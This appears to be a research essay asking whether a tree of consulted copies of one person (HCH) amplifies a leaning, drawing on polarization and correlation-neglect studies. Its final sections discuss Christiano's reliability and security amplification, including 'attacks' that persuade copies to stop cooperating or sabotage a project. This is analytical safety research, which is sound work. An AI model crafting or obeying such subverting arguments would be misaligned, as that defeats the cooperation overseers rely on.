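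The effect of speaking is small. Students spoke about each of the five issues 2.6 times on average, so repetition would account for about 0.23 points, roughly a quarter of the difference between discussed and undiscussed issues. Still, the classic explanations leave out repetition because they concern what people learn from others.

Some groups showed a much larger effect of speaking than others. To find out why, Brauer and colleagues transcribed part of the conversation in sixteen groups, choosing those with the largest and smallest effects. The effect was larger where members took up each other's arguments more often (r = 0.62). It was only weakly related to how often people repeated their own arguments (r = 0.35, not significant). The quality of the arguments did not explain the result. However, picking groups from the two extremes tends to inflate correlations, and the researchers checked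 several features of the conversations before settling on members' use of each other's arguments. They had also lost the recordings of three of the four groups with the largest effects and used other groups instead.

### When someone takes up your argument

The second study tested this pattern directly. Forty-six groups of three students talked for sixteen minutes in a more normal discussion. The researchers secretly told two members of each group to keep bringing up two issues each. The third member had to reuse the others' arguments in half the groups, with phrases like "I agree with Andy", and avoid reusing them in the other half. The researchers dropped two groups whose members disagreed too much, which left 44.

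Speaking again made people more extreme, while hearing others did not. The table gives the change in distance from neutral, in points on the 29-point scale.

| Change in extremity for each additional | Study 1 | Study 2, all groups | Study 2, arguments reused | Study 2, reuse discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement made | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Statement heard | 0.05 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |
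| Person heard from | 0.21 (p = 0.051) | not measured | not measured | not measured |

The effect of speaking was three times as large in groups where the third member reused arguments, but the difference between the two kinds of group was only marginally significant. It became significant when the researchers left out one group whose members said at least thirty times that they knew nothing about the issue. They had good reason to leave it out, but a result that depends on leaving out one group in 44 is fragile.

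I find three other problems more troubling. First, the groups that reused arguments did not polarize significantly more overall than those that avoided it. They differed only in how closely a member's shift tracked how often he spoke. Second, the members told not to reuse arguments also had to avoid saying "Good point!" or "I agree!", so the lack of approval may have affected their companions more than the lack of repetition. Third, the researchers counted how often people spoke instead of fixing it in advance. People who were becoming keener on an issue may have talked about it more, although the secret instructions should have limited this.

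Brauer and colleagues suggest three reasons why hearing your own argument from someone else might strengthen your view. It may make the argument more vivid, make you feel responsible for having persuaded someone, or reassure you that the argument was a good one. They think reassurance is the most likely.

### What has a copy already said?

A copy of Hugh who receives one question and answers it once has not repeated anything in the tree. He may have told his friends many times that the high street should close, but that is already part of the leaning of +2 that every copy starts with. None of the copies remembers what the others said, so a thousand copies who each state their view once are not like one man who states it a thousand times. Repetition therefore can't cause a shift within a node that answers only once. Mere thought still could, but it could also shift Hugh if he thought about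 the question alone.

Hugh, who asks the questions, is in a different position. If he consults ten copies one after another and begins each message with something like "I'm inclined to close the street, but what about the deliveries?", he states his leaning ten times. If each statement moved him as far as it moved the students, his leaning would rise from +2 to about +2.3 on the figures from the first study, or to about +3 on those from the second. This extrapolates well beyond the results, since nobody in the first study spoke about an issue more than six times and the students were talking to other people. Downing and his colleagues also suspected that the effect would fade with time, but Hugh gives his answer as soon as he has finished consulting, so it might not have time to fade.

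He could ask many useful questions without repeating his view. For example, asking "How many customers arrive by car?" doesn't reveal whether he favours the closure, and a copy doesn't need to know that to answer.

Copies could also repeat Hugh's own arguments back to him. If he writes that the street would be quieter, a copy may well begin his reply by agreeing. Hugh has little reason to feel reassured by this, because he knows a copy would like any argument he likes, and he has no reason to feel responsible for persuading someone who already agreed. But the repetition could still make the argument more vivid to him, even if he knows the reply came from a copy.

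### Three people, or one person three times?

Brauer and colleagues concluded from their first study that hearing three people has more effect than hearing one person three times. Their evidence is indirect, because they estimated the effects of statements and people in separate analyses and did not test the difference between them. Each additional person brought nearly two additional statements on average, so the effect of 0.21 points per person comes to about 0.11 per statement, compared with the 0.05 they found for statements in general. Different people may also have given different reasons, whereas copies of one person answering the same question would not.

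*Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) provides a cleaner comparison. Students read statements in favour of preserving open land in New Jersey, supposedly from a discussion among five homeowners, and then guessed what share of the state's homeowners supported the idea. Those who read three statements from three homeowners guessed 72%, those who read the same three statements from one man guessed 66%, and those who read only one statement guessed 57%. The pattern was the same among students who correctly remembered how many people had spoken.

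Weaver and colleagues report that, across their studies, one person speaking three times had on average 90% of the effect of three people. That figure seems to compare the ratings themselves, which were already fairly high after a single statement. In the New Jersey study, one person repeating a statement raised the guessed percentage above its single-statement level by a little over half as much as three people did.

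Princeton students knew that most of their fellow students opposed adding professional schools, so at first one student's repeated support for the idea did not sway their estimates of campus opinion. After they spent about five minutes reading an unrelated article, their estimates shifted toward that student's view. Hugh might similarly discount a familiar argument when he reads it in a copy's reply, then overestimate how widely it is supported after reading several other replies.

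However, these students were estimating how popular an opinion was, and Hugh already knows that his copies share his opinion. The experiment doesn't show whether the repeated statements changed the students' own views on open land. Three copies who answer the same question in the same words seem more like one person speaking three times, while three who have studied different parts of the problem are more like three people. Neither study can settle which comparison is right, because only Brauer and colleagues measured people's own views and only Weaver and colleagues kept the statements the same.

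## How much is the agreement of copies worth?

Hearing several people give the same opinion should make Hugh surer of it only if they could have made different mistakes. If he treats his copies as separate people, he could become more certain and more extreme in his opinion without learning anything new.

### Five copies who agree

Suppose Hugh is 60% sure that closing the high street would increase the shops' takings. He asks five copies, and each replies that he is 60% sure too. Their answers are easiest to combine as odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 60% chance is odds of 1.5 to 1, and independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds. If Hugh sets his own opinion aside, starts from even odds and treats the five answers as independent, he gets odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which makes him 88% sure.

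He should be much less sure if the copies tend to make the same mistakes. The effective number of opinions is the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information as a given set of correlated ones. For $n$ opinions it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the opinions. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if their errors are identical. The formula assumes that each opinion rests on a signal equal to the truth plus a normally distributed error, that all the signals are equally accurate, and that every pair is equally correlated. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ signals has an error variance of $\sigma^2(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$, the same as the average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent signals.

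Under these assumptions, five answers of 60% turn even odds into odds of $1.5^{n_{\text{eff}}}$ to 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the five copies count as 5/4.2, or about 1.19, independent opinions, and Hugh should be about 62% sure. With a correlation of 1, they count as one opinion, and he should stay at 60%.

| Correlation | Five copies count as | Hugh's confidence | Unlimited copies count as | Hugh's confidence |
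|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 88% | no limit | approaches 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 66% | 2.00 | 69% |
| 0.65 | 1.39 | 64% | 1.54 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 62% | 1.25 | 62% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 60% | 1.00 | 60% |

The effective number of independent opinions can never exceed $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.8 a million copies are worth one and a quarter opinions. The calculation applies only to questions with a true answer. If Hugh asks whether a quiet street is worth a longer drive, his copies' agreement only reflects preferences he already knew he had.

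### How alike are one person's guesses?

Researchers can't question copies of a person, but they can ask the same person twice. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions twice and found that the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, an effect they called the "crowd within". A second guess made immediately was worth about a tenth as much as another person's guess, and one made three weeks later was worth about a third. Two guesses therefore counted as about 1.1 or 1.3 opinions, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.8 and 0.5 in the formula. A later preregistered replication did not find the benefit of waiting. Other experiments, including one by Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig in 2009, found that averaging helped more when people based their second guess on different assumptions.

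Much larger samples come from a Dutch casino chain, which invited visitors in 2013, 2014 and 2015 to guess how many small objects were in a container shaped like a champagne glass. The closest guess won €100,000, and many people guessed more than once. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed the 1.2 million guesses. Averaging one player's guesses improved accuracy, but averaging ten guesses by one player was still slightly less accurate than averaging two guesses by different players.

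Some of this improvement came from players learning as they went. To remove the effect of learning, the researchers averaged each player's guesses in random order. They estimated that even an unlimited number of guesses by one person would then be worth only as much as one guess each from 1.46 to 1.57 people. Since the limit in the formula is $1/\rho$, this implies a correlation between 0.64 and 0.68.

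The limit exists because averaging removes a person's random error but leaves his systematic bias. Suppose the high street carries 400 cars an hour, and Hugh tends to overestimate traffic by 100. Three copies might guess 470, 510 and 520, which average 500. A thousand copies would average very close to 500, which is still 100 too high. A stranger who tends to underestimate traffic would help him more than the thousandth copy. In the casino data, the variance of personal biases was about twice the variance of the random error in each person's guesses. Strangers can't remove a bias that everyone shares, though. In 2015 the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was 86% too high.

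Guesses that a player entered together had a correlation above 0.8, while guesses several weeks apart had a correlation of about 0.5. The players chose when to guess, so those who waited may have differed in other ways. But even if the effect of the first guess had faded completely, unlimited guesses by one person would have been worth at most one guess each from two people.

Copies who answer the same question from the same memories are more like a player entering several guesses at once. Their correlation is probably above 0.8, because the players had a reason to vary their guesses and the copies, who can't see each other's answers, do not. It is probably higher still on political questions. As van Dolder and van den Assem point out, all the players saw the same container, whereas in many other settings people have further sources of personal bias. On the high street question, these could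 include the newspapers Hugh reads and the neighbours he talks to. The correlation should be lower if each copy spends a day investigating a different part of the problem.

Shared bias can cancel the benefit of a second opinion even between two different people. Minson and colleagues (2011) studied pairs of people who made estimates together, and the pairs were usually more accurate than individuals. The exception was long-term dance partners estimating their own performance scores. Both partners tended to be too optimistic, and combining their estimates did not improve accuracy.

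### Counting one source twice

People often treat opinions that share a source as independent evidence, an error called correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, measured it with a game in which participants estimated an unknown number and earned more for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased but imprecise estimate. Some participants received all four estimates. Others received A's estimate and three reports, which averaged A's estimate with B's, C's and D's respectively.

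In one round, the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the reports were 10.5, 11 and 6. A participant could recover each original estimate by doubling the report and subtracting 12. The four original estimates average 7.75. Anyone who averaged the four numbers on the screen would answer about 9.9, because A's estimate would get 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

On a scale where 0 means correct reasoning and 1 means complete neglect, the median participant scored 0.68 when the reports shared a source and 0.05 when they did not. Tripling the payments lowered the shared-source median only to 0.65, and participants did no better in later rounds. Participants were split, however. In a statistical model with two types, about a sixth of them were close to 0 and the rest were around 0.8.

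When Enke and Zimmermann had the intermediaries pass on separate estimates multiplied by 1.5, almost all the participants corrected for the exaggeration, so they were not simply taking every number at face value. People apparently find it easier to allow for a source that exaggerates than for several reports that repeat part of the same information.

People also make this error in ordinary reading. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave people four articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving and one predicting that it would not. The four favourable articles cited four different experts for some readers and the same expert for others. The two groups' confidence in the economy differed by only 2 points out of 100. Readers in the same-expert group were 13 points more confident than people who had read one article on each side.

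This could be reasonable, because four journalists who choose the same expert may have checked that she is reliable. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore used essays by students who lacked the expertise to check anything, and put the same six facts in every favourable essay. Compared with a single essay, four essays with one source still raised confidence by 11 points, and four essays with different sources raised it by 12.

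### Confidence without accuracy

Advisers who share a source can make people more confident in worse answers. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, asked people to estimate the calories in foods and then revise their estimates after seeing other people's. Independent advice made the revised estimates more accurate, but people were more confident after interdependent advice, because it agreed more. They seem to have taken disagreement as a sign of poor advice, although advisers who make different errors will disagree. Hugh's copies would usually give him interdependent advice, which would reassure him because it agreed.

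Talking to others may also make people more confident because they have to explain their choices. In three studies, Heath and Gonzalez (1995) tested several explanations of why people become more overconfident after interacting with other decision makers, and this one fitted their results best. If so, Hugh might gain some confidence just by explaining the problem to a copy, whatever the copy replied.

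Confidence can make opinions more extreme. *Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (Baron et al., 1996) reports four studies in which people's opinions became more extreme when others agreed with them. Female students who rated how attractive people were gave more extreme ratings after agreement and less extreme ones after contradiction. Dental patients gave more extreme ratings of how comfortable the chair was when another patient or the dentist agreed with them. In another study, people gave more to charity after hearing agreement.

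In the fourth study, Baron and colleagues found statistical support for the idea that agreement made people more confident and that this confidence made their ratings more extreme. This kind of analysis can't prove the order of events, but it suggests that people can polarize without new arguments or rivalry. Hugh would polarize this way only if his copies' agreement made him more confident. The students and patients heard from other people, whose agreement was at least some evidence that they were right.

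### Credulous groups

Glaeser and Sunstein (2007), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, built a model of group polarization around the failure to discount shared sources. They begin with people who reason perfectly. Each person has one imprecise signal of a quantity that is probably near zero. Since the signal may be wrong, his estimate falls between zero and the signal. When people pool independent signals, they have more evidence and can safely move further from zero.

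Let $P_0$ be the precision of what everyone believes beforehand and $P_1$ the precision of each signal, where precision is one divided by the variance. A person with signal $S$ estimates $P_1S/(P_0+P_1)$. If $P_0$ is 4 and $P_1$ is 1, three people with signals of 0, 1 and 2 start with estimates of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. After they share their signals, all three estimate 3/7, or about 0.43. Everyone is now more extreme than the most extreme member was before, even though nobody made a mistake.

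Glaeser and Sunstein then suppose that a fraction $\nu$ of the variance in each signal's error is common to everyone. For a group of $I$ people, the correct estimate becomes

$$\frac{P_1\sum S_i}{(1+(I-1)\nu)P_0+IP_1}.$$

The term $1+(I-1)\nu$ is the same discount that appears in the effective number of opinions. Glaeser and Sunstein's "Credulous Bayesians" replace $\nu$ with a smaller number, $\lambda\nu$. A person with $\lambda = 1$ fully allows for shared error, and one with $\lambda = 0$ ignores it.

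For copies with identical signals, $\nu$ is 1. Suppose Hugh's signal is +4 and the two precisions are equal, so he starts with a leaning of +2. If he pools the signals of five copies and makes the full allowance, he stays at +2. If he makes half the allowance, he moves to +2.5, and if he makes none, he moves to about +3.3. The amplification factors are 1, 1.25 and 1.67. Even with unlimited copies and no allowance, he could not go beyond +4 in one round, because the signal itself is +4.

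In the model, the more people neglect shared error, the more extreme and less accurate their beliefs become, and the more they underestimate how wrong they may be. If they neglect it enough and the shared error is large enough, adding members makes the group less accurate. The group of three in the earlier example also became more extreme, but its estimate improved on average.

Glaeser and Sunstein argue that real groups are credulous, citing the Colorado experiment, in which people polarized although they had little new information to give each other. This evidence is indirect, since comparison with others or repetition could have caused the same shift. They also cite an experiment in which 19% of people who answered alone agreed that society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of people who learned that four others agreed. But many of these people gave up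 a view they would otherwise have held, whereas Hugh's copies would support the view he already has.

Enke and Zimmermann provide better evidence that people make this error. They also suggest it could explain group polarization, and they show mathematically that the resulting bias grows with the number of correlated signals. But their participants worked alone, estimating numbers, so the link to discussion remains an inference. Glaeser and Sunstein think credulity is usually sensible, because most people who tell us about a restaurant or the weather know something we don't. The same credulity would mislead Hugh among his copies.

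### Could feedback produce certainty?

The philosopher Steven Hales argues that groups can polarize much further if their members keep responding to the group's opinion. In *How to Build an Epistemic Echo Chamber* (Hales, 2025), a group becomes more confident than its average member, and the members then raise their confidence to match it more closely, which makes the group more confident still. In his example, 100 people are each 55.2% convinced of a claim, and Hales calculates that the group is collectively 80% sure. The members see this and move up to 56.5%, which makes the group 90% sure. As this repeats, everyone approaches certainty.

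The calculation comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, which Hales illustrates with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Heads wins the best of three tosses 64.8% of the time and the best of five about 68.3%. With enough tosses, heads is almost sure to win. Likewise, the majority of a large enough group of voters is almost sure to be right if each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent.

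Hales says he can do without the assumption of independence because he is explaining how groups reach certainty, not the truth. But his calculation still depends on it. Five copies who answer identically are like five people reporting the same coin toss. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, heads wins 60% of the time however many people report it, so the group is no surer than its members and the cycle never starts. Being 55.2% sure of a claim is also different from voting for it 55.2% of the time. If all 100 people are slightly more convinced than not, all 100 will presumably vote for the claim, and no one can tell from the vote how sure they should be.

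To the objection that the members are only recycling old evidence, Hales replies in part that each step can be reasonable even if the result is bad. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two people who each act in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He also cites the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who argues that people who rely on the same source still add something, because each judges it by his own standards before vouching for it. This is a fair point about four journalists who choose the same expert, but it hardly applies to copies, because they judge a source by the same standards.

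His third reply relies on Aumann's agreement theorem, under which two rational people who start with the same beliefs about what is likely cannot knowingly continue to disagree, even if they have since seen different evidence. Copies who are all 60% sure on the same evidence already agree, so the theorem gives them no reason to become more or less sure. Hales's cycle could still describe copies who mistakenly treat each other as independent, and a tree might repeat that mistake at several levels.

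### Is it enough to know that they are copies?

Hugh has a clearer reason than most people have to discount his advisers' agreement, because he knows that his copies have read everything he has. Most people can only guess whether their colleagues all read the same article. When five copies give the same verdict on a question, Hugh can count it as one opinion without any calculation.

Experiments suggest that knowing about a shared source does not always stop people from overcounting it. Enke and Zimmermann's participants could see a diagram of who reported to whom, and most still counted computer A's estimate too often. In one experiment, Yousif and colleagues asked people to identify the sources before rating their confidence. Articles that shared one source still raised confidence by 11 points, within 3 points of the effect of articles with different sources. In another experiment, people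 made the same error immediately after stating that a consensus from different sources was more believable.

Familiarity may influence people without their noticing. Weaver and colleagues concluded that a repeated opinion seems popular because it comes to mind easily, not because people consciously reason about the repetition. If belief works the same way, Hugh could know exactly where an opinion came from and still find it more convincing the fifth time he encounters it.

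A hint can help a great deal, though. Enke and Zimmermann told one group to "think carefully about what the intermediaries do" and to consider what it implied for their estimates. The median neglect in this group was 0.09, compared with 0.68 without the hint. In a simpler version of the task, the median was zero even without a hint. Enke and Zimmermann concluded that most people have the necessary math skills but approach the problem in the wrong way when it is moderately complex.

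The two sets of experiments are easier to reconcile if we distinguish noticing a shared source from knowing how to adjust for it. Once participants in the computer game saw the problem, they could work out the original estimates exactly. Readers of the articles had no such method, so they may have known that a repeated source was worth less, but not how much less. Hugh's simple rule for identical questions is to count all the answers as one.

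Replies to different questions are harder to interpret, because each may mix a new finding with the copies' shared starting view. Suppose Hugh is at +2. One copy finds evidence about the shops that points to −2 on its own, but reports 0, halfway between the evidence and his original view. Another finds evidence about traffic that points to +4, and reports +3. If Hugh averages his own view with the two reports, he gets about +1.7. If he first separates the new findings from the reports and averages his view with those instead, he gets about +1.3. Both results are closer to neutral than his original view, but the first average gives that view two thirds of the weight instead of one third.

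This is the same mistake Enke and Zimmermann's participants made, and Hugh may not notice it, because the two replies disagree and look independent. His copies are unlikely to warn him if they share his habit of overlooking it. More careful advisers might not help either. Enke ran experiments on a related error, in which people overlook how someone selected the information they see. He found that a simple reminder corrected most people, but seeing the beliefs of more rational participants did not.

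Hugh could also discount what his copies tell him too much. If he dismisses the copy who studied the shops as "only me", he will ignore what that copy learned about deliveries. He should give almost no weight to a copy's agreement, but he should give a new fact from a copy as much weight as if he had discovered it himself.

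## Does passing questions down a tree amplify a leaning?

If Hugh gives his starting view too much weight when he combines two replies, the copies who wrote those replies probably did the same with the answers they received. In a deep tree, each level could therefore lean a little further than the one below it. Whether this happens depends on what the copies can tell each other, which is very little in the basic version of HCH.

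### How a tree differs from a discussion group

The table compares an ordinary discussion with basic HCH and with strong HCH, a variant in which copies can hold longer exchanges.

| | Discussion group | Basic HCH | Strong HCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears whom | Everyone hears everyone | A copy hears from the copies he consults | The same, but he can write back to them or put them in touch with other copies |
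| What a participant knows | The whole question and his own facts | One question, plus whatever Hugh knew at the start | Also the earlier messages in his exchange |
| How long he takes part | For the whole discussion | Until he has answered once | For as long as someone writes to him |
| Whether he sees others' positions | Usually | Only if a question or answer reveals them | More often, as exchanges get longer |
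| Who combines the answers | The members together | The copy who asked | The copy who asked |

Ought is a research organisation that studies how people can split up hard tasks. Its *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a basic version in which each worker sees only his question, the sub-questions he has asked so far, and their answers. Each sub-question goes to a separate worker. A leaning can therefore pass down the tree only through the choice and wording of sub-questions, and back up only through answers and summaries. Every copy also starts with Hugh's leaning, but that leaning affects a copy's answer only if the question touches on its subject.

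The wording of a question can affect which leaning is amplified. Sunstein points out that the same people might support more job opportunities for women and also be sceptical about "feminism", so discussion could push them further in either direction, depending on which of the two they were asked to discuss. Copies of Hugh could likewise favour a traffic scheme when asked how to make streets safer for children, and oppose it when asked how far the council should restrict driving. A committee member who finds a question slanted can say so and suggest a better one, but a copy who sees only the question may not know what it is for.

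The final answer can be one-sided even if nobody makes an obvious mistake. Ought warns that some failures may go unnoticed even when every worker does his best with the page in front of him, because no one sees the whole. For example, if each of twenty copies asks one question too few about the costs of a scheme, each omission looks trivial on its own page.

### When copies can write back

In strong HCH, Hugh can continue a conversation with a copy who has answered him. As Ought describes it, each reply comes with a pointer that identifies the answering copy in his present state. Hugh can use the pointer to send a follow-up message, or give it to another copy, who can then question the copy who answered.

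Follow-ups let Hugh clear up misunderstandings, for instance by asking which shops a copy had counted. They also bring back some features of ordinary discussion. An adviser can repeat to Hugh that he favours a scheme, and the two can take up each other's arguments, as students did in the experiments by Brauer and colleagues. If two copies question the same adviser, they share a source, and Hugh may not notice.

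Some versions of HCH add a shared memory that all the copies can read and write to. Copies who are still working could then see what most of the others think. The echo chambers that Hales describes depend on this kind of feedback. In basic HCH, answers travel only upwards, so no copy can adjust to a consensus he helped to form.

But strong HCH also lets Hugh undo the effect of a leading remark, which no committee can do. Suppose he asks a copy about deliveries, then mentions that he favours the scheme, and finds the next reply suspiciously agreeable. He can use the old pointer to return to the copy as it was before it heard his opinion, and ask again in neutral words. Real workers can't forget a conversation on request, so Ought suggests giving each message to a new person, who relies on the written record up to that point.

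### One question, three ways of asking

Suppose a city council asks Hugh whether to ban cars from the city centre. He slightly favours a ban, at +2, and can consult eleven copies of himself, who must answer without help. How far his view shifts depends on what he asks them.

Hugh might ask each copy for a verdict and count the votes. Eleven identical copies would all vote for the ban, and he could tell the council that his advisers were unanimous, although each supported it only mildly. A vote shows which side a copy is on but not how strongly he feels. If Hugh asked for ratings instead, their average would be +2 and his leaning would not change.

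Differences in mood and memory don't prevent this exaggeration. If each copy independently has a 70% chance of voting for the ban, a majority of the eleven will favour it 92% of the time. Asking the eleven copies instead of Hugh alone therefore cuts the council's chance of hearing a no from 30% to 8%.

Hugh could instead ask one copy for the best case for the ban and another for the best case against it. This at least shows him the opposing arguments, and a copy who spends a day on them may find something that changes his mind. But the leaning can enter twice, even when everyone is trying to be fair. Suppose there are five equally good arguments on each side. The copy arguing for the ban finds all five, but the copy arguing against it finds only three, because arguments for driving come less easily to him. Hugh then gives those three arguments two thirds of the weight they deserve, so they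 count as two against the other side's five.

The third habit is to ask only narrower factual questions, such as how many people drive into the centre on a weekday, what happened to shops' takings in cities that tried a ban, and how many disabled residents would need an exemption. Questions like these give a copy little opportunity to express an opinion about cars. Hugh's leaning can still affect which facts he asks for. If nine of his eleven questions are about noise, air and accidents, even accurate answers will leave him with lopsided evidence. His leaning can also affect how he weighs the answers, since no traffic count can measure how much a quiet square is worth to someone who now has to take two buses.

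The leaning therefore enters mainly through Hugh, at the top, when the copies answer factual questions, but through every copy when they vote. This difference would matter more in a deeper tree, because more levels of factual questions mostly add information, while more levels of voting would push the result closer to unanimity. If each of the eleven copies first took the majority verdict of eleven more, the chance of a no would fall from 8% to less than one in ten thousand.

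### What ten levels could do

Let $g$ be the amplification factor for one round of consultation. If each level starts with the leaning of the level below and multiplies it by $g$, then after $d$ levels a leaning $x$ becomes

$$g^d x.$$

| Factor at each level | After 1 level | After 3 levels | After 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 2.59 |
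| 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.73 | 6.19 |

A factor of 1.2 per level multiplies the leaning by about six over ten levels, while a factor of 0.9 reduces it to about a third. The Finnish groups that discussed Swedish freely had factors of about 1.1, which would multiply a leaning by about 2.6 over ten levels, though those groups were made up of different people who met once.

The formula can't hold for many levels on a scale with ends. With a factor of 1.2, Hugh would go from +2 to almost +5, the top of the scale, in five levels. The formula can hold for longer if we measure confidence by the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper limit. Ten levels at 1.2 would then take Hugh from 60% sure to about 92% sure.

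The factor is also unlikely to be the same at every level. Questions near the bottom of a tree tend to be narrow, such as how wide a road is, and a leaning on car bans has little effect on the answers. If only the top three levels amplified the leaning, a factor of 1.2 would multiply it by 1.7 instead of 6.2. The formula also implies that a neutral person stays neutral, but the mock juries' rising awards give us reason to doubt this. If arguments for a ban were easier to make and this added 0.3 points at each level, ten levels would take a neutral Hugh to +3.

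### Repeated meetings and fresh copies

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that each level starts where the one below finished. This fits a group that keeps meeting better than it fits a tree. Sunstein imagined such a group in an untested thought experiment, with members meeting every month to discuss and vote, and he called the repeated discussions iterated "polarization games".

Sunstein also asked why real groups ever stop polarizing, and found no adequate answer in the research. He guessed that something outside the group usually intervenes, such as new members bringing new arguments or leaders finding that a different position suits them better. But a group can become extreme faster if members who dislike its direction leave. Nobody leaves a tree of copies, but nobody with a different outlook joins it.

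Unlike the members of Sunstein's group, each copy of Hugh starts afresh at +2. He reads answers from below that may lean further, but he has not spent months getting used to the more extreme view. His situation is closer to Myers's 1977 experiment, in which a fresh group that saw already shifted answers did not go beyond them. If copies behaved the same way, the factor would be above one at the first level and about one at the next. However, Myers's participants saw positions without arguments and were not copies of each other.

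A slightly better model lets each copy combine his own leaning with what he reads. Suppose he gives his own leaning a weight of one half, gives the answers from below the other half, and takes those answers to be 20% stronger than they are. A copy at the bottom, who has no one to consult, is at +2. The next level up reaches +2.2, the one above that +2.32, and the one above that +2.39. However deep the tree, the leaning never passes +2.5. In general, if copies give the answers a weight $w$ and exaggerate them by a factor $m$, the leaning approaches

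$$\frac{1-w}{1-wm}\,x,$$

as long as $wm$ is less than one.

The result depends heavily on how much weight each copy gives to the answers it receives. If copies gave the answers 80% of the weight, the limit would be five times the original leaning, and ten levels of consultation would multiply the leaning by 2.3. But in the experiments where people unknowingly received their own earlier estimates as advice, the average weight they gave it was never above 39%. At that weight, the limit is only 1.15 times the original leaning. If Hugh were this stubborn, his copies' exaggerations would affect him less, but he would also be slow to accept what they discover.

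Lost facts are harder to recover. Suppose copies at the bottom find 100 new facts, half of them favouring the ban, which pass through four summaries on the way up. At each level, a copy keeps 90% of the facts that support the ban and 60% of those that count against it, perhaps because the supporting ones seem more relevant to him. About 33 supporting facts and 6 opposing ones reach Hugh. Each copy in between starts afresh at +2, but he can't consider facts that were dropped before they reached him. A tilt in what the copies pass on can therefore build up from level to level even if their opinions don't become more extreme.

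### Chance failures and shared ones

The debate about HCH in AI safety has mostly been about whether a tree of cooperative copies would itself be cooperative, rather than whether it would amplify a leaning. Christiano distinguishes failures that affect one copy by chance from failures that would affect every copy in the same situation. He was thinking of copies who stop trying to help, but the distinction applies equally well to a leaning.

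The larger the tree, the more likely it is to contain at least one chance failure. If each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of ten does is about 10%. A tree with three levels and ten questions per copy has 111 copies, which raises the chance to 67%. Christiano's remedy, reliability amplification, combines several fairly reliable copies into a more reliable group. Three copies talk for a while, propose one action each, and then vote for all the proposals they approve of. The group picks one of the most popular proposals. If a simple majority of three decided, a 1% chance of failure would drop to about 0.03%.

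The same arithmetic makes an error more frequent when each copy is more likely than not to make it. If each copy has a 70% chance of giving the wrong answer, a majority of three gives it 78% of the time. Voting removes chance variation, which on a contested question may include the occasional doubts that would have moderated Hugh's answer. In Christiano's procedure, copies also talk to each other before they vote, so it resembles the laboratory groups that polarized more than the basic tree does.

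More copies can't fix the second kind of failure. Christiano uses "attack" to mean a sequence of messages that makes a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. If that argument works on one copy, it will work on every copy that sees it. Security amplification is the problem of combining copies into a group that is harder to mislead than any one of them. Christiano hopes to solve it by decomposition, in which the copies break a question into pieces simple enough that perhaps no copy ever has to read the whole of a misleading argument.

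To make this precise, Christiano imagines a person picking questions at random, sometimes by picking a question and then a sub-question that comes up in answering it. If $\mu(Q)$ is the chance of picking question $Q$, its complexity is $-\log \mu(Q)$, so rarer questions are more complex. A sub-question is simpler than the original if it could also have come from many other questions. When each question has 16 sub-questions, someone who sees one of them should have no more than about a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original. Christiano did not expect this to be the final definition.

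This condition would also help keep a leaning out. A copy who reads "How many people drive into the centre on a weekday?" can't slant his answer towards the ban, because he can't tell whether the question is about the ban or a plan for road repairs, a car park or a fire station. He could tell the purpose from "What is the best argument for banning cars?" Christiano's proposed method, meta-execution, goes further by letting copies judge parts of a question without seeing what they refer to. One copy might consider whether a conclusion $x$ follows from premises $a$ and $b$ without knowing that $x$ is about cars. Since people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they like, hiding the conclusion could make the copy fairer.

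But decomposition works only if the simplest questions are safe. Christiano was fairly comfortable assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful person, but quite uncomfortable assuming the same of $10^{30}$ questions. A political leaning would show up much earlier, at the first simple question about politics. He also thought security amplification would probably fail if random questions often misled the person to begin with. He later added that meta-execution can't work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

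Hiding the whole question can also keep the copies from using some of the person's skills. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written many critiques of these proposals, gave the example of translation. Someone may translate a sentence well without being able to explain how, but he can't use that skill if each copy sees only one word. Hugh may similarly sense whether a street will feel pleasant in a way that no list of traffic counts would reproduce.

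Christiano also suggests outlining the steps that persuaded someone and asking whether they should have persuaded him. If the argument passes this check, and an outline of the check passes the same test, he isn't sure that we should still call the argument misleading. A shared leaning could pass all these tests, because the copy who reviews the outline finds the same steps convincing. This is the right result if the leaning simply reflects what Hugh values, but a leaning based on a mistake about the shops could pass in the same way.

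### Patterns that spread and answers that support themselves

Christiano also worried that, because copies repeat some ideas and drop others, passing messages through the tree would select for ideas that people like to repeat, whether or not they are true. In the worst case he considered, these ideas would come to act like agents with aims of their own. He thought his two kinds of amplification could probably deal with this, but that researchers lacked the tools to analyse it.

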